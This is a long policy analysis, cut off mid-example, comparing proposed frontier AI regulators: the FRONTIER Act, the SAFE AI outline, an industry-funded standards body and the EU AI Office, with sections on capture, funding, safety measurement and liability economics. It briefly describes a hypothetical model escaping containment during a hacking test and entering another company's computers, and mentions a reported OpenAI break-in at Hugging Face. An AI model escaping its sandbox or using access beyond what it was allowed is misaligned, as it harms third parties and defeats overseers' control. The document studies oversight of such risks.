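The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. The Under Secretary would receive incident reports, keep a register of large developers and license private inspectors. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), describes the official's power to make rules as narrow. Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to issue rules on the contents of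 safety frameworks, the inspectors' licences, and which changes to a model or framework are big enough to need new disclosures.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts this long list of duties with the bill's few provisions for the office. A single line in the definitions creates the Under Secretary's position. The bill's only funding is a fee on large developers that covers the cost of registering them, so Congress would have to fund everything else.

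Duties increase with the size of the developer. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must report serious incidents and publish a report on each new model by its release date. A "large" developer, which has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years, must also register, publish a safety framework and follow it. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Since a company has to meet both figures, a well-funded laboratory with no revenue would fall into neither category, however capable its model was. The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them, even if better methods made dangerous models much cheaper to train.

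Large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have followed their own frameworks. Because a company could follow a poor framework, very large developers must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private inspector licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards are good enough. The IVO can see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, and its work covers models that the company uses only internally. At least every six months, it must send its findings to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time.

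The IVO's standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. A catastrophe means a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Read as arithmetic, the standard is roughly:

probability of benefits × size of benefits > probability of catastrophe × size of catastrophe

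On this reading, a very useful model could pass despite a risk that would make a less useful one fail. Two honest inspectors could also reach opposite conclusions, because nobody can reliably estimate most of these numbers.

A developer would choose its own IVO, much as banks once chose their rating agencies, but the bill adds protections that the rating system lacked. An IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. It would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate solution. However, victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

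The bill as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives is less clear about what happens when an IVO finds a problem and the company won't fix it. It sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing an IVO access or failing to answer its recommendations, but none specifically for failing to carry them out. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might close this gap.

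The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but wouldn't need their agreement. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, it would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs.

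The Secretary would normally start with a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary must make a new finding to renew it. Except for constitutional claims, courts cannot review a provisional order until a final order replaces it, so a provisional order that expired might never reach a judge. A company that defied a provisional order for all 45 days could owe $450 million, at $10 million a day. Anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

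These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If that had been the government's reason for the June export controls on Anthropic, it would have had to use this procedure, put its reasons in writing and notify Congress. The president would still have plenty of influence, because the Secretary is a cabinet member whom the president can dismiss.

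Trahan's office published revisions to the FRONTIER Act on 19 November 2026. They would establish an Office of AI Security with a Senate-confirmed head and let it order companies to make corrections. The president would still choose the nominee, but senators could question them in public. The power to order corrections would probably make more difference from day to day, because the regulator could act on a worrying inspection report without declaring an emergency.

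### The SAFE AI outline

On the same day, another bipartisan group in the House, made up of Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. According to the announcement, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would introduce compulsory safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties under strong government oversight. The government would also have emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", with due process for the companies, and states could add stricter rules.

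The announcement doesn't name the office that would hold these powers. Beyer presented the outline as a blueprint and asked for comments while the sponsors worked on the text. Maloy said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work. These reviewers could be government or private examiners, and the choice affects how many experts the government has to hire.

*Frontier AI Framework* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that a regulator set safety standards and that government examiners test each developer's models and inspect its safety practices from the outset. The examiners would check both whether a company followed its own framework and whether that framework was adequate, the two jobs that the FRONTIER Act gives to private organisations. The group would allow emergency intervention when existing standards had not kept up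 with a threat, but a court would promptly review it. A company under a provisional order from the Commerce Department would have to wait longer for court review.

Beyer is also helping to launch a House caucus on AI safety with George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The caucus could help the sponsors of the two House bills settle their differences, but it would have no power over developers.

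### An industry-funded standards body

Hassabis published his plan for a Frontier AI Standards Body on 14 July 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit frontier models to the body up to 30 days before release, and it would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Review would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

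Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes a proposed body, overseen by the federal government, in which a board of independent technical experts would review AI models. The industry would pay for the body's staff and computing power, while government agencies and national laboratories would help design the tests. The article reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised the idea.

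Within days, the press reported that the White House was considering a similar plan. The plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, would create an independent regulator reporting to the SEC. Anthropic and OpenAI had complained that the government's interventions in June were excessive, and officials wanted a more predictable process that would also satisfy banks worried about hacking. Claims Journal reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan but that the president had not yet seen it. The plan's tests, its funding and the SEC's exact role were unsettled.

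The plan also had opponents close to the president. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, reacted to a strong new Chinese model by complaining that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. On 14 September Trump dismissed fears of AI taking over the world as a hoax, and Solender reports that the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, had warned the day before against overly burdensome rules. Lawfare was still describing the Treasury-backed plan as a proposal in September, and Congress has not created the body. The SEC couldn't make it compulsory without a new law, because its authority covers the securities business and it can't order a software company to submit a model for testing.

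Hassabis's plan leaves open several details that would affect the body's independence. Three policy experts writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, including former AI officials from the National Security Agency and the government's standards institute, ask whether the body would have guaranteed access to models or need each company's permission. At FINRA, public representatives must outnumber industry representatives on the board. The three experts would go further and split the funding. Money from outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, so developers would have no financial influence over the definition of "safe", while AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment.

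### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission created the AI Office in 2024, inside its department for digital policy. In 2025, the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, including technical specialists and lawyers. Some of them promote European AI or fund research, so the number supervising frontier models is smaller. EU taxpayers fund the office, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to dangerous models. But the office is not independent of the Commission, and the commissioners who decide on penalties also manage Europe's trade relations with the United States.

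European law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and it places the heaviest duties on the developers of such models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need permission to release the model.

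Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, and it can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Act has no fast procedure like the Commerce Department's 45-day order, and it may not cover a model that a company never sells in Europe.

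Enforcement seems to have begun in August, with reported requests for documents on developers' internal security. Penalties may take much longer. The Commission opened formal proceedings against the social network X under another digital law in December 2023 and first fined it two years later. A frontier developer might release several generations of models in that time.

### Broad principles or detailed rules?

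Each of these bodies would have to decide how detailed its rules should be. A detailed rule might require a developer to give a model 100 million tokens for each attempt at a hacking test. A broad principle would require the developer to test hard enough to find out what a determined attacker could achieve. Companies can follow the detailed rule easily, and an inspector can check compliance without knowing much about AI. But Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached 100 million tokens in AISI's tests, so the detailed rule might have been inadequate from the start.

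Jonas Schuett and colleagues set out this choice in a 2024 paper, "From Principles to Rules". They thought legislators should begin with broad principles, because nobody yet knew which safety practices worked best and developers had the most information. Regulators would closely supervise how companies applied the principles, and would probably replace more of them with specific rules as the evidence improved. The paper predates the American bills described here, but it is still true that a principle restrains a company only if someone outside the company knows enough to reject its interpretation. For this reason, Schuett and colleagues also wanted governments to build up expert regulators urgently.

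Without those experts, a duty to take adequate precautions leaves each company to decide what is adequate. An agency with few specialists might do better with crude rules that it could enforce. The European Union combines the two approaches, with broad duties in the AI Act and more specific commitments in a code of practice. The FRONTIER Act relies on a very broad principle, that benefits should outweigh catastrophic risk, and lets each IVO propose methods for applying it. The Under Secretary must approve those methods, so the office needs its own experts even though private organisations do the inspections.

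Americans for Responsible Innovation would have the regulator set standards that could become stricter but never looser. This would stop a future administration from quietly weakening them. The rule would work best for general standards, since it could also keep in place a detailed test that proved expensive and useless.

### One model under two systems

Suppose a very large developer starts training a model in January, lets its own engineers use it from April and plans to sell it in July. In May, during a hacking test, the model escapes onto the internet and enters another company's computers, but nobody is hurt.

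Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the developer needs no one's permission to start training in January, but it must already be registered and have published its safety framework. Its IVO can ask to see the developer's records and systems at any time. Once the engineers start using the model, the Under Secretary receives a summary of the risks of internal use, normally every three months.

After the escape in May, the company must report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it has lost control of the model. The bill requires companies to report loss of control even when it causes no injury or damage, which the state laws generally don't. If the IVO then decides that its last favourable report is no longer valid, it has seven days to send a new one to the company and the Under Secretary. The company has a week to answer, and the IVO has another week to assess the answer.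 The Under Secretary must receive both the answer and the assessment within three weeks of the company receiving the report.

Even if the IVO still thinks the safeguards are inadequate, it can't stop the release. Only the Secretary of Commerce can do that, by finding an imminent risk of catastrophe, and an escape that hurt nobody may not be enough to show one. Otherwise the company can start selling the model in July if it has published its report on the model by then. The November revisions would also let the Office of AI Security order the company to repair its containment.

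Hassabis's standards body would learn about the same model much later, because it would review models shortly before release. It might first see this one in June, a month after the escape. It would test the model's abilities in hacking, biology and deception. While review was voluntary, the company could skip it or release the model despite a bad result. Once review became compulsory, the body could presumably keep the model off the American market. If Bessent's version followed FINRA's rules, the company could appeal to the SEC.

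If the company cancelled the release and kept the model for its own engineers, the FRONTIER Act's inspections would continue, but a review tied to release would never happen. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face mainly involved a model of this kind. But only the compulsory version of Hassabis's plan would give an outsider a routine chance to refuse a release. A legislature could combine inspections during development with a decision before release.

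### The designs compared

| Design | Legal form | Coverage | Powers before release | Emergency powers | Funding | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ControlAI's agency** | Independent commission | Training above 10^25 operations, data centres and applications | Can refuse a licence to train | Board can shut down a model | Fees from companies | President nominates members from both parties; industry pays |
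| **Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938** | Programme in the Energy Department | Models above 10^26 operations | Compulsory testing with no pass mark | No stop order | Taxpayers | Separate from industry; Secretary answers to the president |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Under Secretary in the Commerce Department; a full office in the November revisions | Models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger companies | Private inspections; November revisions add power to order corrections | Secretary can stop a model for 45 days, then for renewable 90-day periods | Mostly taxpayers; developers hire their inspectors | Inspectors must be independent of industry; Secretary answers to the president |
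| **SAFE AI outline** | Federal oversight; announcement names no office | Frontier models | Safety frameworks and an outside check | Can stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement |
| **Hassabis's standards body** | Self-regulatory organisation; under the SEC in Bessent's version | Frontier models | Review up to 30 days before release, at first voluntary | None described | Industry | Board of independent experts under federal oversight |
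| **EU AI Office** | Part of the European Commission | Heaviest duties above 10^25 operations | Can demand documents and test models, but doesn't approve them | Can restrict or withdraw a model, with no fast procedure | EU taxpayers | Separate from industry; Commission makes the decisions |

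## How could a dedicated regulator fail?

Congress could create any of these bodies and still get poor oversight. The new regulator might cover the wrong companies or depend on the companies it regulates for expertise. It might have too few staff, or no reliable way to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. A government could also use it to punish a company it disliked. Supporters have a serious reply to each objection, but some replies are much stronger than others.

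### Drawing the boundary

Most frontier AI laws cover models above a training-compute threshold, which made sense while developers improved models mainly by training them with more computing power. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes how quickly that changed. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. Such a model does better when it has more computing power to work on a question, and that power doesn't count as training compute. The much smaller o1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly below the bill's threshold.

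Counting the operations has become harder too. A company may use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed training run from a saved copy, and a law has to specify whether that computing counts. If models start to learn continuously after release, everything their customers do with them might count as training. A developer might also use a covered model to find a far more efficient design, then use that design to train a second model below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that lawmakers could settle these questions, but that states might settle them differently, which would give companies a reason to exploit the gaps.

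A law could instead cover models that show dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would discourage developers from looking for those abilities. The June executive order partly avoids the problem by having the government run its own tests, but a developer must first agree to hand over the model.

A new agency's work would also overlap with that of existing agencies. The AI Now Institute points out that the FTC already applies its rules on deception to AI and that the FDA has issued guidance on AI in medical devices. Congress would have to transfer some of this work to the new agency or make the agencies cooperate.

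Ball and Ramakrishnan's answer is entity-based regulation, which targets companies instead of models. In their example, a law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. Officials can follow changes in a few companies' budgets more easily than changes in how models are trained. Alternatively, Congress could count only spending on computing, or cover every developer that has trained at least one model using more than 10^26 operations.

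Once a company is covered, its duties can extend beyond its models. If a developer guarded a powerful training method badly and a foreign government stole it, a rule about models would not apply, because nobody had taken a model. Entity-based rules also avoid arguments over whether an updated model counts as a new one. The company could report major new capabilities at fixed intervals and tell the regulator about big decisions in between.

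This approach also reduces the overlap with other agencies. The new regulator would supervise how developers train, test and secure their models, while the FDA would keep evaluating the diagnostic tools that hospitals buy. The two would have to work together if a defect in a model made a tool unsafe, so they would need the legal power to exchange confidential information.

A developer might try to escape a spending test by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. But banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and a regulator watching so few companies would probably notice. The more serious limit is that dangerous abilities may become cheap to develop. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to the possibility that companies well behind the frontier might one day sell models that help people make biological weapons. A spending test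 could also miss a developer that cheaply imitates the leaders.

Entity-based regulation therefore solves the boundary problem for the leading companies but not for capabilities that have already spread. The FRONTIER Act combines a compute threshold with a revenue test, which is less effective. The threshold brings back the difficulties of counting compute, and the revenue test exempts a well-funded lab that has nothing to sell.

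### Capture and entrenchment

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Anderljung and colleagues argued for regulation in 2023 but acknowledged this danger. Licensing could also entrench established companies, because a company with a licence benefits when its rivals wait for theirs.

A frontier AI regulator would be especially exposed to capture by the industry because most of the experts work for the companies. AI Now describes how industries influence other regulators. Officials who expect to look for a better-paid job in the industry they regulate have a reason not to offend it. As FDA commissioner, Scott Gottlieb promoted the development of cheaper versions of biological medicines. He joined the board of Pfizer, a leading maker of them, within four months of announcing his resignation. Consulting firms can work for a regulator and the companies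 it regulates at the same time. AI also creates its own conflict of interest, because a regulator would probably need cloud computing to run its tests, and the main American providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all sell AI products.

In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues published interviews with 17 experts about how companies influence AI policy. Fifteen of the experts mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials work on, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts were mainly worried that capture would lead to weak regulation, regulation with the wrong priorities, or none at all. Companies can pursue these outcomes even without an AI agency. In August 2025, a political group called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the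 investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

One defence against entrenchment is to regulate only the largest companies. *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would limit its rules to a handful of well-resourced developers. The scheme would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so a captured regulator would at least have to defend its record.

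This would protect small firms from paperwork, but it wouldn't remove the barrier of a licence. A challenger has to spend heavily to catch up with the leaders, so it would need a licence just as it began to compete with them. Entrenchment is mainly an objection to licensing. Duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents are less of a problem, because a company can carry them out without waiting for approval.

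Dependence on the companies' expertise is harder to fix. Congress could ban officials from taking industry jobs for several years, but AI Now notes that such bans can make it hard to hire good people, especially in fast-changing technical fields. A specialised agency may be at greater risk than a general one. The FTC deals with most of the economy, so it is hard for one industry to dominate it. A frontier AI regulator would deal with the same few companies every week. It would know much more about them, but also hear their point of view more often than anyone else's.

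### Too few people and too little money

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small US government body that already tests frontier models, has struggled. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including overheads, the full amount would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget is almost 100 times larger.

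In June, a House committee unanimously approved a bill to give the center a permanent legal basis and authorize $20 million a year. Obernolte, who wrote the bill, called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million. He also proposed removing a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire. He withdrew both amendments, saying nobody yet knew the right figures.

The center has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns took the job in April and lost it within a week. The Washington Post reported that officials had pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in conflict with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher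 who had joined in 2024, left at about the same time.

By November the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it still had no permanent director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the head of the center's parent institute was filling in and that the center had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Members of Congress had been asking why since August.

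Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is much better funded and staffed than the American center. ABC News puts the center's budget at about an eighth of AISI's, which suggests that AISI receives roughly $80 million a year. AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, over twice as many as the American budget could pay for at $250,000 each. AISI's 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, describes it as the largest and best-funded team in its field. The institute also lists more than £15 million in research grants, which is more than the American center's annual budget.

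Critics of the FRONTIER Act fear that its new office would repeat the American center's problems. In June its sponsors circulated a more generous draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which would have authorised $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts more than the usual government rates. The bill introduced in July dropped both provisions. Even the June draft did not guarantee the money, because Congress usually funds programmes in a separate law from the one that authorises the spending.

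Supporters of a regulator can reply that Congress could fix all this if it wanted to, and Britain's example shows that a government can hire good testers. Money is not a real obstacle either. If five "very large" developers shared a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million a year. To count as very large under the bill, a company must have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so the fee would be at most:

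$20 million ÷ ($10 billion ÷ 3) = 0.6% of its yearly AI spending

This objection is a weak argument against regulation in principle, but it is more convincing as a prediction of what Congress would create. Charging the companies fees would make the agency's budget more reliable but would also make the agency somewhat dependent on them. Fees would not help the agency keep its experts if the White House removed directors for having worked at a company it disliked. The people who know frontier AI best have usually worked for one of the developers.

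### Measuring safety

In the 2024 article "AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem", Neel Guha and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, examined four popular ways to regulate AI: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They found that all four faced the same practical problems. Government has to coordinate and enforce the rules, which can easily grow to cover far too much, and there was no technical agreement on how to measure qualities such as safety and trustworthiness. Disclosure is of limited use if officials can't check what a company tells them, and a register needs a clear definition of what belongs on it. An agency can't fairly refuse a licence, and an auditor can't fairly fail a company, without a standard to apply.

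Guha and colleagues also warned that the goals of AI regulation can conflict. For example, an auditor checking whether a system treats racial groups fairly may need data on race that privacy rules discourage companies from collecting. They recommended designing each rule around a specific harm and checking that the government could carry it out.

Since then, California and New York have passed laws that require disclosure and incident reporting, and the EU has begun to enforce its own rules. Government testers have also gained experience with several generations of models. But Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy write in a July 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations that there is still "no settled science of frontier assessment". Once models reach the top of a test's scale, their scores no longer show how they differ. Testers often don't report how uncertain their results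 are. A certificate can also become outdated when the developer changes the model.

The three experts recommend certifying a company's processes and its continuous monitoring instead of grading a model on a particular day. They also want any new body to admit that its early findings are provisional. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that governments should build institutions that can produce good rules, as well as choosing the rules. One example is a register of frontier models, which officials could use to identify which companies to question without having to make any judgement about safety.

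A regulator can enforce many useful rules without measuring a model's overall safety. An inspector can check whether a test machine is connected to the internet, whether the company keeps records of what its agents do, and how quickly it can shut them down. OpenAI's failures in July were in areas like these, and a rule on containment or monitoring could have addressed them.

Good processes still don't guarantee a safe model, because the people who design them may not know which precautions work. Checking processes is enough for supervision, containment rules and incident reporting, but not for a licence that depends on a pass mark or for the FRONTIER Act's requirement that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Courts wouldn't avoid this problem, because a jury deciding whether a developer took reasonable care would have the same poor safety measurements.

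### A government that can stop a company

The export controls of June 2026 showed how much a government can harm a developer. *US lifts export ban on Anthropic's powerful Fable, Mythos AI models* (The News International, 2026) reports that the government ordered Anthropic to suspend public access to Fable and Mythos, which were unavailable for more than two weeks. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing its national security concerns. Anthropic still did not know why the government had imposed them, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

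A company that has lost its main products will agree to a lot to get them back, so a future government could demand concessions unrelated to safety, such as a better deal on a military contract. It could also help a favoured company by testing its models quickly and its rivals' slowly. If the tests were secret, outsiders would find it hard to detect either abuse. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it.

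Political pressure can affect the testers too. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the American center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the government could change or play down the center's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the center more attention and money.

Supporters of a regulator reply that the government already has these powers, as it showed in June, and that a new law could limit them. The FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure, for example, would require written reasons. Courts can also limit them. Legis1 notes that in March a federal judge temporarily blocked a presidential directive telling federal agencies to stop using Claude.

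This reply only partly succeeds. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could stay in force much longer than the June shutdown did before a court reviewed the evidence behind it. Making the regulator independent would help less than it once would have, because since 2020 the Supreme Court has been removing limits on the president's power to dismiss agency heads. Congress can still require published standards, written reasons and a quick appeal. These requirements would make abuse easier to prove, but they couldn't prevent it.

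### Separating the rules, the equipment and the tests

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy were writing about the plan for an industry-funded body modelled on FINRA, but most of their concerns apply to other designs. They thought the choice of legal form was the easy part and identified five unresolved questions:

- **Independence:** Industry funding creates conflicts of interest. Giving public representatives a majority on the board helps, but those representatives may develop conflicts of their own.
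- **National security:** Test results may themselves be secrets, and a body with early access to every frontier model would be a major target for spies. It could turn into a branch of the intelligence agencies, or avoid secret work and miss serious dangers.
- **Legitimacy:** Allied governments may not accept the judgements of an American body funded by American companies. The public may not trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.
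- **Access and talent:** Companies currently decide, one release at a time, what outside testers may see. They also employ most of the people who could do the testing.
- **Measurement:** The tests are not yet reliable enough to support confident certificates.

Their main remedy is to separate three jobs: writing standards, providing shared testing tools, and evaluating models. No industry money would support the writing of standards. Companies could fund the tools through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs AI benchmarks. Organisations with a record of public service would do the evaluations. For example, RAND, a research institute with long experience of classified work, could work with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which specialises in civil rights.

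Funding agreements would last several years and guarantee access to models, including those a developer uses only internally, so that the developer couldn't quietly withdraw funding or access. A small group from the intelligence agencies would advise on threats but not write the tests. The evaluators would publish general ratings, give detailed findings to the developer in confidence, and classify the most dangerous details.

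Under this plan, developers would find it much harder to buy a favourable verdict than banks did under the old credit rating system. The plan also offers some protection against government officials inventing or hiding a danger, because several organisations would have tested the same model. On a Lawfare podcast about the article, Nguyen called for "more voices outside of the frontier labs and the governments".

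The plan's weakness is that it would spread a small number of experts across several organisations. The standards would also need funding, and Congress has so far been reluctant to spend much on AI testing. The plan would give a regulator better evidence but would not replace one, because evaluators could not stop a dangerous release. A public authority would still need the legal power to act on their findings.

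### Any regulator, or only a new one?

Poor measurement and the misuse of power are objections to any regulator that can stop a model, new or existing. The June controls, for example, came from the Commerce Department, which is more than a century old. Compute thresholds cause trouble for any law that singles out frontier models, whoever enforces it. Capture is a danger for both new and existing regulators, but a greater one for an agency that oversees a single industry.

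The objections that apply only to a new body are more limited. Such a body would take time to set up, its responsibilities would overlap with those of older agencies, and it would have to compete for scarce experts before it had a reputation. An existing agency would need the same experts, but it would already have offices, lawyers and a budget.

Existing agencies may lack the legal authority to supervise frontier developers. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency had claimed more power over electricity generation than the Clean Air Act gave it. Under that ruling, AI Now explains, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. An agency that tried to regulate frontier developers under a statute written for something else could lose in court for the same reason. Congress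 would probably have to pass a new law even to give this work to an existing agency.

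## Why might one law not be enough?

If Congress has to pass a new law anyway, it could put all its rules for frontier developers in that one act. Economists have good reasons to think a single policy tool, such as a safety rule or a right to sue, often can't control a danger alone. But one statute can contain several tools, so the need for several doesn't necessarily justify passing more than one law.

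### Goals and instruments

Tinbergen's rule, which the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen worked out in the 1950s, is that a government with several independent targets generally needs at least as many policy instruments. A target is a result the government wants, such as a certain level of employment, and an instrument is something it controls, such as a tax rate.

The reason is simple algebra. Suppose one instrument, z, affects two targets:

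y₁ = a × z and y₂ = b × z

Once the government chooses z to get the y₁ it wants, y₂ is fixed at (b ÷ a) × y₁, whether or not that is the right amount. For example, higher fines for breaking a safety rule may prevent more accidents, but no fine, however large, will compensate the victims. Compensation requires another instrument, such as a right to sue.

The instruments also have to work differently from one another. Two testing rules that both rely on the developer's own results may achieve little more than one. Tinbergen's rule applies to hitting exact targets, so a government that only wants to keep a risk below some limit may need fewer instruments.

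How many goals AI policy has is partly a matter of judgement. In *The limits of liability* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil distinguishes the risks that developers impose on other people from the shortage of safety research. Liability can make a company pay for the harm it does, but it gives the company little reason to fund research that its rivals can copy. Weil therefore suggests prizes and subsidies for safety research.

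### Why use two tools to prevent accidents?

Tinbergen's rule explains why prevention and compensation may need different tools, but not why a government would use both regulation and liability for prevention alone. The standard explanation comes from the Harvard economist Steven Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984). In the model, companies can spend money on care, which makes an accident less likely. Ideally, each company would minimise the total cost to society:

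care + probability of accident × harm

Under liability, a company minimises its own cost instead:

care + probability of accident × chance of being sued × (harm or assets, whichever is smaller)

A company takes too little care if victims might not sue or if the harm could exceed its assets. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it can't pay for all the harm it causes.

The regulator in Shavell's model can force every company to take a certain amount of care, so neither problem matters. But it doesn't know how dangerous each company is, so it has to set one standard for all of them, based on the average risk. Companies that pose little danger then spend too much on care, and the most dangerous ones spend too little.

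Using both tools can correct some of these mistakes. The standard makes the less dangerous companies take a minimum of care, and the threat of lawsuits makes the more dangerous ones take more care than that. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would if nobody could sue.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, an earlier version of the article, works through a numerical example. Each company would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm in an accident, with every amount equally common. If regulation is the only tool, the best standard is $86.12 of spending on care. The results change with the companies' assets and the chance that a victim sues:

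| Assets | Chance of suit | Better tool if used alone | Best standard if used together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

A $70 standard affects only companies that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. The rest already spend more because they fear being sued. In the bottom row, the threat of a lawsuit is so weak that no company spends more than the standard requires, so adding liability to regulation has no effect.

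Shavell's reason for adding liability is weaker for frontier AI than in the model, because a regulator with only five or ten developers to watch could learn a lot about each and set different requirements for them. The reason for adding regulation remains strong, because even a very rich developer could cause more harm than it could pay for. Shavell's companion article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), also considers administrative costs, which tend to favour liability because courts act only after someone has suffered harm, while inspectors must be paid every year.

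### When companies can't predict the courts

A company may take the wrong amount of care even if it can pay damages and victims are certain to sue. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, studied negligence cases, in which a company has to guess how much care a court will later require.

Extra care makes harm less likely, and it also helps the company by making a court less likely to find the company careless. If the company is almost sure what courts require, a little more care greatly reduces its chance of losing, so it tends to take too much care. If it has very little idea what they require, a little more care hardly changes that chance, so it tends to take too little. It may also take too little care when extra precautions are expensive or when it expects courts to be lenient.

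A minimum safety rule helps when companies would otherwise take too little care, but does harm when they already take too much, because it pushes them to take even more. As in Shavell's model, a regulator should usually set the minimum below the ideal level of care when liability also applies.

The 1987 version, by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, gives genetic engineering as an example of a new technology for which it is very uncertain what courts will require. Frontier AI is now in a similar position, since no court has decided how secure a sandbox must be. The paper also suggests using regulation alone when a lawsuit has no chance of succeeding, which might happen when a harm is so new that nobody understands its consequences but people suspect they could be catastrophic. The theory therefore supports using both regulation and lawsuits against a hacking accident that investigators can trace,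 but it may support regulation alone against the worst disasters.

### An example with invented figures

Suppose an AI disaster would cost $100 billion and the developer responsible has only $20 billion. The developer can adopt either or both of two safeguards. An inspector can check safeguard A, a sealed test site, but can't reliably check safeguard B, which is getting engineers to stay alert and stop a test when something looks wrong.

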